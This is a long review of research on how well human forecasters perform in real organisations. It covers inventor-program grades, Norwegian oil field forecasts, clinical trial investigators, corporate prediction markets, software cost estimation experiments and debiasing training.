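Researchers can score only clear forecasts, and forecasters choose how clear to be. The Canadian analysts made 2,315 forecasts that did not depend on some other event, and researchers excluded about a third of these from the main analysis. In 16% of the 2,315, the analysts used words such as "could" or "might" and gave no number. Coders could not clearly classify the outcomes of about a fifth of the forecasts that did have a number.

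To check whether these omissions mattered, Mandel and Barnes counted every vague forecast as 50%, and the Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.097. But a 50% forecast never scores worse than 0.25, while a confident mistake can score as high as 1. The check therefore cannot show how the analysts would have done if they had been required to give numerical probabilities on the subjects where they preferred to write "might".

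The study left out a further 15% of the analysts' judgements because they took the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Governments often need this kind of forecast when choosing a policy, but nobody can score it unless X happens.

Tournament organisers select questions as well. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that IARPA chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, and that most were due to resolve within a year. That range excludes near-certainties, on which every forecaster would have scored well, and the very unlikely events that are central to questions about rare hazards. A company relying on these results for a 20-year investment would have to assume that skill over a few months carries over to decades.

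The people studied were not a random sample either. Usually only 5% to 8% of the finance executives replied to each survey, although Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. More importantly, people were not assigned to their professions at random. Cautious people may choose intelligence work, and boards may promote executives who sound certain. Comparing professions therefore cannot show how much a finance chief's forecast ranges would improve in a job with daily feedback and a manager who checks the forecasts.

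## Track records inside companies and research groups

People inside companies and research groups mostly forecast the results of their own products, oil fields and experiments, and their forecasts help decide which of these go ahead. The finance chiefs, by contrast, forecast a stock market they could not influence. The closest match to commercial forecasting with little data is the Canadian programme for inventors that Åstebro and Koehler studied, where analysts judged products that nobody had yet sold.

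### Engineers' grades for new product ideas

Inventors paid the programme a fee, about US$185 in 1995, to assess an idea. An analyst, usually an engineer, spent five to seven hours on it and rated it on 37 cues, such as profitability and development risk. The analyst then formed an overall view without a formula, and colleagues met to agree on a grade. A, B and C were favourable to varying degrees, while D and E meant the inventor should stop. Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask whether they had ever sold the product.

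| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Share that reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

Of the 559 ideas from the first period, 60 reached the market, or about 11%. If a favourable grade counts as a forecast of success, the analysts were correct on 78.9% of the ideas, including 45 of the 60 successes. But 103 of the 148 ideas they favoured failed.

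Someone who called every idea a failure would have been right 89.3% of the time. That rule would be useless to an inventor because it never identifies an idea worth pursuing. It scores well only because missed successes and wasted investments count equally as errors. Suppose each failure loses one unit of money and each success earns ten. Backing the 148 favoured ideas would then earn 45 × 10 − 103 = 347 units, backing all 559 would earn 101, and backing none would earn nothing.

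The analysts ranked ideas well. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure from the first period, the success had the better grade about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Better grades also went with higher returns. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those with an A or B, −13.2% for those with a C and −28.5% for those with a D.

Åstebro and Koehler say the later forecasts were still accurate because 81.1% were right. However, the table implies that the analysts favoured only 14 of the 40 later successes, and that a success had a better grade than a failure only about 60% of the time. Most of the correct forecasts came from giving nearly every idea a D. A statistical model based on four of the cues did no better, correctly classifying 80.5% of the ideas used to build it but only 66.2% of the later ones.

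A company can correct the overall level of such forecasts, without changing how its analysts rank ideas, by using the success rate of earlier ideas with the same grade. The rates from 1989–1993 would have predicted about 33 successes among the 465 later ideas. The actual number was 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The method worked even though the ranking had become less reliable.

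### Why letter grades are a weak test of calibration

The analysts never stated probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler had to infer them. They built a statistical model that used the cue ratings to predict whether an idea would get a favourable grade, and its predictions were correct for 503 of the 559 ideas. They then treated the model's probability for each idea as the analysts' forecast of success. These forecasts were too high and too extreme, as the theory of case-based judgement predicts when success is rare and hard to foresee.

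But the model estimates how likely the analysts were to favour an idea, not the chance they would have given it of reaching the market. Its average probability has to match the share of ideas they favoured, which was 26%. Only 11% succeeded, so the analysts would appear to overpredict success even if they knew that most ideas with a C would fail. They may well have known this, because the programme's senior analyst, before seeing any data on the success rate, expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed. The method also makes consistent analysts seem more extreme, because the model's probabilities move closer to 0% and 100% as their grades become more predictable.

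The study is therefore good evidence about ranking but weak evidence about calibration. The programme could easily have tested calibration by asking analysts to write a percentage next to each grade.

### Norwegian oil forecasts and actual output

Oil companies in Norway do state ranges. When a company commits to developing a field, the regulator asks it to forecast the field's yearly output. The company gives a mean, a low figure that output has a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, compared these forecasts with actual output for fields approved between 1995 and 2017. They had usable ranges for 32 fields over the first four years of production:

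| Actual output over four years | Share of fields if forecasts were calibrated | Actual share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 10% | 59% |
| Between the low and high figures | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high figure | 10% | 10% |
| Below the mean forecast | About 50% | 84% |

The companies' forecasts were too high and their ranges too narrow. Most misses were fields that produced less than forecast. Lowering the forecasts without widening the ranges would not have been enough, because about 30% of fields produced less than half the mean forecast while 10% exceeded the high figure.

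Bad luck is unlikely to explain the level. If each field had been equally likely to beat or miss its mean forecast, the chance of at least 27 of the 32 missing would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The fields share some influences, such as the cost of drilling rigs, but each has its own reservoir, and the companies approved them over 22 years, so their results are much closer to independent tests than a hundred experts' forecasts of one solar price.

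The 31% hit rate is less certain. Bratvold and colleagues combined each field's yearly ranges by adding their variances, which assumes that errors in different years are unrelated, but a weak reservoir is likely to produce less than forecast every year. If the errors in all four years were perfectly correlated, the correct four-year range could be about twice as wide, and more fields would have fallen inside it. Early guidelines also did not specify what probability the low and high figures should represent. A later presentation, *Biases and their value-destroying impacts* (Begg, 2025), gives hit rates between 26% and 50% for about 500 Norwegian forecasts from 1995 to 2021, still far below the intended 80%.

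Begg also reports a test in which 1,123 people on training courses, mostly from oil, gas and mining, gave 80% ranges for ten quantities, some of them about their own company. The ranges contained the true value 30% to 40% of the time. Oil companies' forecasts have similar hit rates, even though the companies have detailed reservoir models and months to prepare. The causes may differ, though, because much of the companies' shortfall comes from placing the range too high.

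Repeated feedback corrected neither error. Output was about half the forecast for fields approved around 1996, slightly above it for those approved around 2008, and back to about half by 2017. The hit rate did not improve, although companies increasingly used probabilistic methods. Bratvold and colleagues removed the effect of late starts from these comparisons. Since 69% of projects started late, and the average delay across all projects was 202 days, the original forecasts were even more optimistic than the table shows.

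Fields did tend to recover. From the sixth year onwards, average output was above forecast, and after 20 years total output was close to the original figure. But most of the fields that recovered needed investment that was not in the original plan. Early output also matters most to the decision to go ahead, because money earned sooner is worth more.

The pattern also appears outside Norway. *Production Forecasting Optimism* cites a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace in which nearly 150 major projects produced only 75% of what was forecast. Projects with known underground problems produced 55%.

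Bratvold and colleagues suspect that some of the optimism is deliberate. Forecasts were more optimistic when oil had been cheap in the preceding years, and a project needs higher output to look profitable when prices are low. But companies that approve only the best-looking projects would also be disappointed more often at such times, even if every forecaster were honest. The evidence linking optimism to oil prices is thin, because it comes from comparing one smoothed curve with prices at four different time lags. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, a follow-up study of 71 forecasts, considered oil prices, field size and reservoir complexity, and concluded that such features do not explain the bias.

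### Scientists forecasting their own trials

Clinical trials are a good test of forecasts about one's own work, because investigators register their targets publicly before they begin. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. The investigators gave the probability that the main result would be statistically significant in favour of the treatment, that they would recruit as many patients as planned, and that they would finish on time. The researchers could score between 104 and 536 forecasts of each kind:

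| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 76% |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 64% |
| Finished on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 55% |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing would score about 50%. The investigators had some idea which treatments would work, but almost no idea which trials would finish on time. Their Brier score on deadlines was about twice as bad as if they had forecast 50% for every trial.

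The forecasters were most optimistic about the running of the trial, which they could influence, and least optimistic about the scientific result. In a larger set of registered trials, 27.3% finished on time, and using that base rate as the forecast for every trial would have improved their score from 0.52 to 0.14. The true rate for all the trials in the survey may be above 13.4%, because the researchers counted a trial as late as soon as its deadline passed. But even 27.3% is far below the average forecast of 72.2%.

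The survey took five minutes and paid nothing, so some investigators may not have thought hard about it. Some may also have been reluctant to admit doubts about a trial they were asking patients to join. The Brier scores cannot show whether an inaccurate forecast came from lack of effort, reluctance or honest misjudgement.

### Scientists forecasting other people's experiments

Scientists can also be too optimistic about other people's work. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), 138 cancer researchers forecast whether other laboratories could repeat published experiments on mice. On average they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the first five repeats did. The forecasters did worse on papers close to their own specialism, with a Brier score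 of 0.61 compared with 0.52 on other papers.

If each repeat had an independent 75% chance of succeeding, all five would fail only about once in 1,000 times. But one project organised all five, and critics blamed its rigid procedures for some of the failures, so the results may share a cause. Because all five failed, the most pessimistic forecasters were bound to get the best scores, so the study cannot show whether specialists are worse at telling sound experiments from unsound ones.

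DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, avoided this problem by using an experiment with varied results. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple, tedious task under 18 conditions, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. The researchers told 208 academics the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast how much the workers did in the other 15.

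The average of the academics' forecasts was off by 5% of the typical score, compared with 8% for individual academics, and was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging just five forecasts gave much of this improvement, which suggests that a large part of each person's error was specific to that person. Professors with more citations were, if anything, slightly less accurate, although the academics had expected the most cited among them to do best. People who had published on a particular kind of incentive were no better at forecasting its effect.

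Non-experts did worse than the academics at forecasting how much people would work, but just as well at ranking the conditions. Individual forecasts in every group had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Averaging the forecasts raised the correlation to 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for a sample of online workers. A company that wants to know only which of several options will work best may therefore not need specialists. However, the online workers resembled the people in the experiment, and few companies could recruit forecasters so similar to their customers.

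This result may not hold for every subject. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both the average answers and the effects of the treatments. Giving the households well-calibrated starting numbers improved their predictions by about as much as a university education would. Anchors that contain good information can thus improve forecasts, though under deep uncertainty perhaps nobody can supply one.

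### Disagreement inside an insurance company

Companies seldom notice how much their experts disagree, because they usually give each case to only one person. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an audit that measured this disagreement at an insurance company. Several underwriters, who set the price of insurance, independently priced the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two.

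Most of the company's executives expected a typical difference of 10% or less, but the median was 55%, the gap between a price of $9,500 and one of $16,700. Claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, differed by 43%.

The auditors found this without knowing the right price, so companies can audit forecasts of new technologies in the same way when the outcomes are decades away. The method cannot detect bias, since the underwriters' average price could itself have been much too high or too low. It does show how much a company could gain by averaging. If underwriters' errors are independent, the average of four underwriters' prices has half the scatter of a single price, so two such averages would typically differ by about 28%, which is still more than the executives expected between two individual underwriters.

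Underwriting is also a fairly favourable case for agreement, because insurers have claims records and written guidelines. People who forecast an untested product have neither, so they could easily disagree more, although under deep uncertainty some of their disagreement would come from using different but defensible models.

### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third firm

A prediction market is another way to combine forecasts. Employees trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a forecast of roughly 70%. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed markets at three large companies. At Google, 1,465 employees traded between 2005 and 2007. The main subject was whether the company would meet its quarterly objectives, but about half the markets covered outside events or fun topics meant to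 attract traders. Ford's markets covered weekly car sales and customers' reactions to proposed features. At the third company, a basic materials producer, 57 people traded on outside events such as commodity prices and economic statistics.

The researchers compared early market prices with forecasts by the companies' own experts. At Ford, the markets' sales forecasts had an average squared error 26% lower than the official forecaster's, which corresponds to a typical error about 14% smaller. There were only 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and an advantage of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Google's markets had a similar advantage with stronger statistical support, but the product managers they were compared with had only suggested likely ranges and may not have put much effort into them. At the third firm, the advantage was 8% to 9%.

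Google's markets were too optimistic, but not about everything:

| Subject of Google's markets | How far contracts on good outcomes were overpriced |
|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 24 percentage points |
| Product quality | 9 points, not statistically significant |
| Demand for products | 4 points, not statistically significant |
| Outside events | 11 points underpriced |

Employees, like the investigators running clinical trials, were too optimistic mainly about their own deadlines. At the third firm, where people forecast events outside the company, the markets showed almost no bias. The finance chiefs fit this pattern because their stock market forecasts were about right on average, although their ranges were far too narrow. Whether forecasts are too high or too low on average therefore seems to depend on whose project it is, while ranges are too narrow even when forecasters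 have no project at stake. The cancer researchers are an exception, since they overestimated other people's work.

Several details help explain Google's optimism. People working on a project, and their friends, made more optimistic trades about it than other employees did. They may have wanted to impress managers or simply believed in their project. New employees were also more optimistic, perhaps because they had not yet learned that the company's targets were ambitious. When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes rose by three or four percentage points for a day or so. A passing change of mood explains this better than a deliberate attempt to influence managers.

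The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced and previously successful traders made money by betting against overpriced contracts, and those who did badly were more likely to stop trading, so the forecasts could improve even if many individuals learned nothing. Results arrived every quarter, and anyone in the company could challenge a price. An oil company's forecasters wait years for results, and a colleague who doubts their forecast has no comparable way to profit from being right.

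Ford's markets on new features had little chance to improve, because the researchers could analyse only about two weeks of trading. Employees gave middling prices to many features that then failed to win enough support in focus groups. Those prices could reflect optimism or simply a preference for buying over selling, and the two can't be told apart because every optimistic trade in those markets was a purchase. The published version of the study (2015) names only Google's optimism as its most notable bias.

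### Which records become public

Researchers see only the forecasts that companies are willing or obliged to release. Norway's regulator gave Bratvold and colleagues access only under a confidentiality agreement, so their results don't show whether some companies forecast better than others. The records also exclude every field that a company decided not to develop. At Google, just over 60% of quarterly objectives had a prediction market. The company left out those that were too confidential or that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Outsiders may therefore know least about the most important forecasts.

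Managers may also dislike what the forecasts reveal. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted prediction markets after the markets forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Companies that keep such markets open and share the data are probably more tolerant of bad news than most, so their forecasts may be less biased than those of a typical company. Google later started a new internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

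### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast inside a company can affect whether it comes true. An inventor who receives a grade of E may give up on a good idea, and the analyst's forecast of failure will then count as correct. Åstebro and Chen, cited by Åstebro and Koehler, estimated that this effect was small and that inventors' efforts depended mostly on the quality of their ideas. But they adjusted for quality statistically, and a direct test would require giving some inventors a random grade.

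A forecast can also lead managers to prevent the outcome it predicts. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new team, and its employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. One of the company's leaders told a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and made the hire that quarter. If the traders had still been pessimistic at the start of that quarter, their forecast would have scored badly because managers had acted on the earlier ones.

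Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to measure such effects by randomly choosing which of Google's objectives would have a market. They calculated that even Google had too few objectives for the experiment to detect a market's effect on a project unless that effect was implausibly large.

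## Experiments that repeat laboratory tests under working conditions

Google had too few projects for an experiment on its own forecasts. Jørgensen and Grimstad avoided this kind of shortage by hiring many companies to estimate the same few software projects and randomly varying what each company read. This is the most direct test of whether a laboratory bias persists at work, because it combines random assignment with professionals doing paid work at their usual pace. Such experiments are expensive and rare, so most of the evidence on why a bias shrinks or grows outside the laboratory comes from studies that change one condition at a time, such as the stakes.

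### Forty-six companies and five software projects

The 46 companies came from 12 countries, mainly in Eastern Europe and Asia. Jørgensen accepted only estimators who had worked on similar projects. The companies received an average of about $1,500 each and planned to spend between 40 and 200 hours on the five estimates. They saw the work as an ordinary job rather than an experiment. The researchers told them that they would not be invited to build the systems, so a low estimate could not win them a contract.

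Companies randomly received either the original specification of a project or an altered one. One altered version had the same text on three pages instead of 12. Another added a preliminary budget of $10,000, enough for about 100 hours of work, and explained that the client had set it without knowing the real cost and would increase it if necessary. A third gave the client's expected dates of 3 February 2008 for the start of development and 23 February for the system's launch.

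| Change to the specification | Median estimate from the original | Median estimate from the altered version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 330 hours | 295 hours | 11% |
| Unrealistically low budget | 956 hours | 724 hours | 24% |
| Three-week schedule | 214 hours | 142 hours | 34% |

A fourth alteration was to mention how little work the client's old system had taken, and this also lowered the median. However, Jørgensen and Grimstad's 2011 paper reports a large and statistically significant drop only for the short schedule. Jørgensen had called the budget's effect significant in a 2008 talk, but the published analysis did not support this.

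In the laboratory, a low anchor had reduced software professionals' average estimate by 78%, from 456 hours to 99. The two anchors were about equally extreme, with the laboratory anchor at 11% of the estimate people gave without one and the field budget at 10%. Yet estimates moved 88% of the way towards the anchor in the laboratory and only 27% in the field. The length of the specification also mattered less in the field. Students had estimated 32% fewer hours from a one-page specification than from a seven-page version of the same text, compared with the 11% drop among companies.

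The budget may still have had a real effect. The companies' estimates for that project varied so widely that, by a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of almost half. Even that drop would be well short of 78%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the laboratory and the field.

Working conditions may not explain all of the reduction either, because other things also changed. The laboratory participants estimated a different system and read a figure in hours, not dollars. The customer in the laboratory thought the figure reasonable, whereas the client in the field called it preliminary. The laboratory results are also averages, which a few extreme estimates can shift, while the field results are medians. A company can conclude that 78% is far too high for its own estimates, but it cannot tell how much of the reduction came from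 more time, better estimators or a more natural task.

The companies' estimates also differed far more than any of the alterations could explain. Depending on the project, the highest estimate was 14 to 68 times the lowest, and the upper quartile was two to three times the lower quartile. Some of this reflects real differences in how fast companies work, but for a client who asks for a single estimate, the choice of company probably matters more than having mentioned a budget. Averaging several estimates would reduce the variation but not the effect of the budget.

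Nobody built the systems for this experiment, so it cannot show which estimates were more accurate. The low budget is unlikely to have improved the companies' accuracy. It could have done so if they tended to overestimate, but Jørgensen and Grimstad note in *Software Development Estimation Biases* that software estimates are usually too low.

### Information that is misleading but relevant

Only the schedule had almost as large an effect as in the laboratory. In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, Jørgensen and Grimstad distinguish irrelevant information from information that is relevant to the work but misleading about how long it will take. The width of the margins is irrelevant to building software, and experienced estimators with enough time mostly ignored it. A deadline is relevant because it determines how many people the company needs. A tight deadline should, if anything,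 increase the total hours, since a larger team spends more time on coordination, but the companies' estimates went down.

One person working full time for three weeks puts in about 120 hours, not far below the median estimate of 142. Some companies may have worked out how much they could do by the deadline and given that as the estimate. Others may have inferred that a client who wanted the system in three weeks expected something simple. That would have been a reasonable guess about an ambiguous specification, so perhaps not all of the 34% was a mistake.

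Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude that companies should concentrate on neutralising misleading but relevant information, and worry less about plainly irrelevant text. Relevant information is harder to neutralise, because a client can easily leave out a description of other software but cannot hide the deadline indefinitely. Forecasts made under deep uncertainty often involve similar information. A government's target date for a new technology affects how much companies will invest in it, so a forecaster cannot ignore the date, but it is weak evidence of how difficult the engineering is.

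Telling people not to build a feature can raise their time estimates more than asking them to build it. In the experiments by Gren and Berntsson Svensson, one group estimated how long a system with four features would take to build, and another estimated a system with five. A third group saw all five, with a note that the last one should not be built. Shape of Code's *Estimation experiments* (2022) reanalysed the data for students and professionals. Compared with the four-feature group, estimates were one to two weeks higher in the five-feature group and three to five weeks higher in the group told not to build the fifth.

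The blog's author thinks these experiments reveal little about real estimates because the specifications were so brief that nobody could work out a sensible answer. On this view, people gave a round number or whatever they thought the client wanted to hear. The students' most common answer was five weeks. Such brief specifications explain why the answers were so scattered, but not why randomly formed groups gave different answers. That difference shows that the wording affected people. The objection is stronger as an argument that the effect would be smaller in real estimates, because someone who knows the software well has better things to base an estimate on than the wording of a note.

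### Basketball experts and jars of marbles

Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, instead started with a task that experts did well at work and then gave the same people an abstract version of it. The 165 experts were writers, commentators, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN, which regularly asked them to forecast the National Basketball Association playoffs.

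The first team to win four games wins a playoff series, so a series has at most seven games. The experts gave one team's chance of winning each game and its chance of winning the series. If the games are independent, the chances for each game determine the chance for the series. For example, a team with a 65% chance in each of its four home games and a 45% chance in each of its three away games has a 64.1% chance of winning the series, so an expert who says 60% is off by 4.1 percentage points. The median gap between the stated and calculated chances was 5 points for the experts and 10 points for readers of an ESPN basketball blog.

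Six months after the 2015 playoffs, an ESPN editor sent the experts questions about drawing marbles from jars. They had to imagine seven jars, each containing 100 black and red marbles, and estimate how likely it was that at least four marbles would be black if someone drew one from each jar. For most of the questions, the researchers had taken the number of black marbles in each jar from the expert's own forecasts for a playoff series, so the expert had already faced the same calculation.

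The average gap was 13.5 points with marbles and 6.6 points with the same numbers in basketball. On marbles, the experts were about as inconsistent as the blog's readers had been on basketball. If the experts had just answered with the share of black marbles in the first jar, the gap would have been about 9 points. In a final question, every jar held 95 black marbles. The correct answer is about 99.98%, but 60% of the experts said 95%.

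Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the typical expert spent almost two minutes on each page. Their average gap also fell from 15 points on the first two sets of jars to 11 on the next two, although they received no feedback. Green and colleagues think the experts had never learned the underlying calculation, but had watched enough playoffs to develop a roughly correct sense of how single games relate to a whole series, which they could use only when thinking about teams and games. If professionals usually rely on this kind of intuition, laboratory experiments with abstract problems will make them look more biased than they are at work.

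An expert's results in basketball also barely predicted their results with marbles. Among the 31 experts who completed four matching sets, the correlation between average gaps in the two tasks was only 0.08. A company that used a test with jars and marbles to choose its forecasters would learn almost nothing about how consistent they are in their own field.

Green and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Only 44 of the 119 invited experts answered questions that matched their own forecasts, although these 44 had been about as consistent on basketball as the others. The experts had produced the basketball probabilities themselves but read the marble ones, and producing the numbers may make people more consistent. Some experts may also have believed that the result of one game affects the next, which is impossible with marbles, though the researchers calculate that strong beliefs of this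 kind would not fit most of the answers. They changed only one set of contextual cues, in one kind of problem, so other types of expertise may transfer better.

The test also measured coherence, not accuracy. Experts and readers forecast two of the same series. The experts' Brier score for single games was 0.318 and the readers' was 0.341, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying 50% for every game, because the underdog won both series.

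The result is less reassuring for long-range forecasts of new technologies, where experts have as little experience of comparable outcomes as they had with the jars. Abstract laboratory problems may therefore overstate bias in routine forecasting but not under deep uncertainty.

### Levitt and List on the laboratory and the field

Green and colleagues present their study as evidence in a long-running dispute among economists. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List argued that researchers cannot assume that people behave the same way in an experiment as they do elsewhere. People in a laboratory know that a researcher is watching them, which can make moral considerations weigh more heavily. The stakes are usually small, the setting lacks the context in which people normally act, and the participants are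 often students instead of people who do the job in question.

Levitt and List were mainly discussing generosity and fairness. A person may well give away more money in front of a researcher, but being watched has a less obvious effect on an estimate of how long a project will take. Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that laboratory results usually hold elsewhere when researchers match the two settings closely. The disagreement is partly about where the burden of proof lies, and it can't be settled for all experiments at once. For errors of judgement, it is more useful to test each proposed difference between the settings separately.

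### Raising the stakes

Many economists have suspected that people would stop making these errors if enough money depended on the answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer very large rewards. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to one reward or the other.

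For the anchoring questions, each student made a number from the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth. The number was either about 20 or about 80, and the students could see that it was arbitrary. They said whether a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated the quantity. The anchoring index was 0.49 with the small reward and 0.51 with the large one. Allowing for chance, the larger reward could have lowered the index to about 0.35 but no further, so most of the effect would have remained.

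The students tried harder when offered more money, spending 39% longer on the questions overall and 24% longer on anchoring. But an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. The larger reward did not reliably reduce base-rate neglect. It clearly helped only on two short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. One was to find the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Enke and colleagues infer that effort helps people reject a bad first thought, but does not help if they don't know how to approach the problem.

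Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they overestimated the effect of a larger reward, predicting that raising it from $1.30 to $130 would improve performance by about 25%.

However, the students could respond to a larger reward only by thinking harder, whereas a company with $100 million at stake can also buy market data, commission a prototype or hire a second team of estimators. The experiment is strong evidence that motivation alone does not remove anchoring, but it does not show whether organisations make better forecasts when more depends on them. It also did not test stakes that reward a particular answer, such as a contract that goes to the lowest bidder.

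### Testing professionals instead of students

Professionals often do no better than students on the same laboratory tasks, which is evidence that the biases found there don't arise only because the subjects are students. Bao and colleagues review experiments in which financial professionals did about as well as students, and some in which they did worse. In one of these, by Glaser and colleagues, professionals were more overconfident than students in a prediction task.

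List and his colleagues found that experienced market participants were less prone to some biases than other people but more prone to another. Haigh and List found in 2005 that professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were more prone than students to myopic loss aversion, which means avoiding a good long-term bet because of its frequent short-term losses. But in a 2003 experiment in a real market for sports collectibles, List found that people with more trading experience showed less of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more highly just because one owns it. Harrison and List later ran auctions at a sports-card show for items whose exact value nobody knew. Dealers bid less than other visitors, and so were less likely to overpay.

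Experience therefore seems to help most when the experiment resembles the trade where people gained it. The cause may be selection rather than experience, since dealers who regularly overpay tend to go out of business. These experiments also concern what people choose to buy, sell or bet on, and only some require a forecast.

Bidding for construction contracts is a closer parallel to estimating costs. When several firms bid for a contract and nobody knows what the work will cost, the lowest bid tends to come from the firm that has underestimated the most, which economists call the winner's curse. Green and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which Dyer, Kagel and Levin found that experienced construction executives fell victim to it in the laboratory as often as undergraduates did. Dyer and colleagues suggested that the executives had rules of thumb that protected them at work but did not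 help in an abstract auction.

Dyer and Kagel later interviewed executives and proposed a different explanation. Construction firms can often amend or withdraw a bid that turns out to be too low. The executives had stayed in business because this limited the damage from bad bids, not necessarily because they bid well. A successful company can therefore have estimators who are as biased as students. The bias becomes dangerous if the company enters a market, such as one for a new technology, where it has to honour its first price.

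In Bao and colleagues' own experiment, the Japanese analysts had more than ten years' experience on average but beat the students only at forecasting the Nikkei share index, which 74% of the analysts had already done within the previous year. The students did better on charts of daily share prices with the company's name and the dates removed. Financial knowledge largely accounted for the analysts' advantage on the Nikkei, while general reasoning ability did not.

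Only 1.6% of the invited members of the analysts' professional association volunteered. Some of these volunteers dropped out before the Nikkei forecasts, the last of the four tasks. If weaker forecasters were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate the analysts' skill on this realistic task. Even so, using professionals instead of students does not by itself make an artificial task a good guide to forecasting at work.

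### More time and familiar tools

The 46 companies had days to make their estimates, whereas people in laboratory experiments usually have minutes. If people start from an anchor and stop adjusting too soon, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, having less time should leave them closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for this effect in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In two of the studies, the anchors had no effect. The students in Enke and colleagues' study spent longer on the anchoring questions when the reward was large, but the anchors influenced them just as much.

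These studies varied how long people thought about short questions, but a company that spends a day or more on an estimate can use the time to divide the system into parts, compare each part with something it has built before, and add up the hours. The client's figure does not directly affect these smaller estimates. Extra time may therefore help only people who have a method and records to work with. The company experiment is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because every company had plenty of time and could use its usual methods.

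Professionals paid their normal rates can still show bias on short tasks. Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 374 developers from outsourcing companies in six countries for about an hour and a half each. One task was to estimate how many lines of code they had written per hour in their last project, after considering whether the answer was more or less than either 1 or 200. Another described the same job as either a "minor extension" or "new functionality". Over the three tasks, estimation bias was present along most of the dimensions examined, including experience, skill, education and role in the company. It was larger among developers who placed more emphasis on their relationships with other people, possibly because they looked harder for hints about what the client wanted. If so, these developers may be more prone to bias at work, where a client gives many more hints.

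Familiar tools may also explain part of the financial analysts' advantage over the students. The analysts could forecast the Nikkei using paid services with live market data and technical indicators, which Bao and colleagues think gave them an edge. The experiment did not test this separately. Giving half the students the same services would show how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from knowing how to use them.

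The companies in Jørgensen and Grimstad's experiment were estimating systems similar to ones they had built before, so they probably resisted a misleading budget about as well as one can expect. Estimators of an untested product would have less experience to compare with the client's figure, and their results could be closer to those in the laboratory.

### Whether training carries over to work

Many organisations try to reduce bias by training their staff. Fischhoff distinguished four levels of training: warning people that a bias exists, explaining how it is likely to affect them, giving them personal feedback, and training them extensively over a long period. According to Jørgensen, being aware of a bias does not help much, except by persuading people to choose a less vulnerable method. Training with feedback can reduce errors on the training exercises. It is harder to show that people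 also make fewer errors weeks later, on a real problem, when nothing reminds them of the training.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge came close to such a test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave 290 graduate students a single training session designed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. The students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, but did not know it was connected to the training. Those who had trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior option, which looked right only to students who had not looked for evidence against it.

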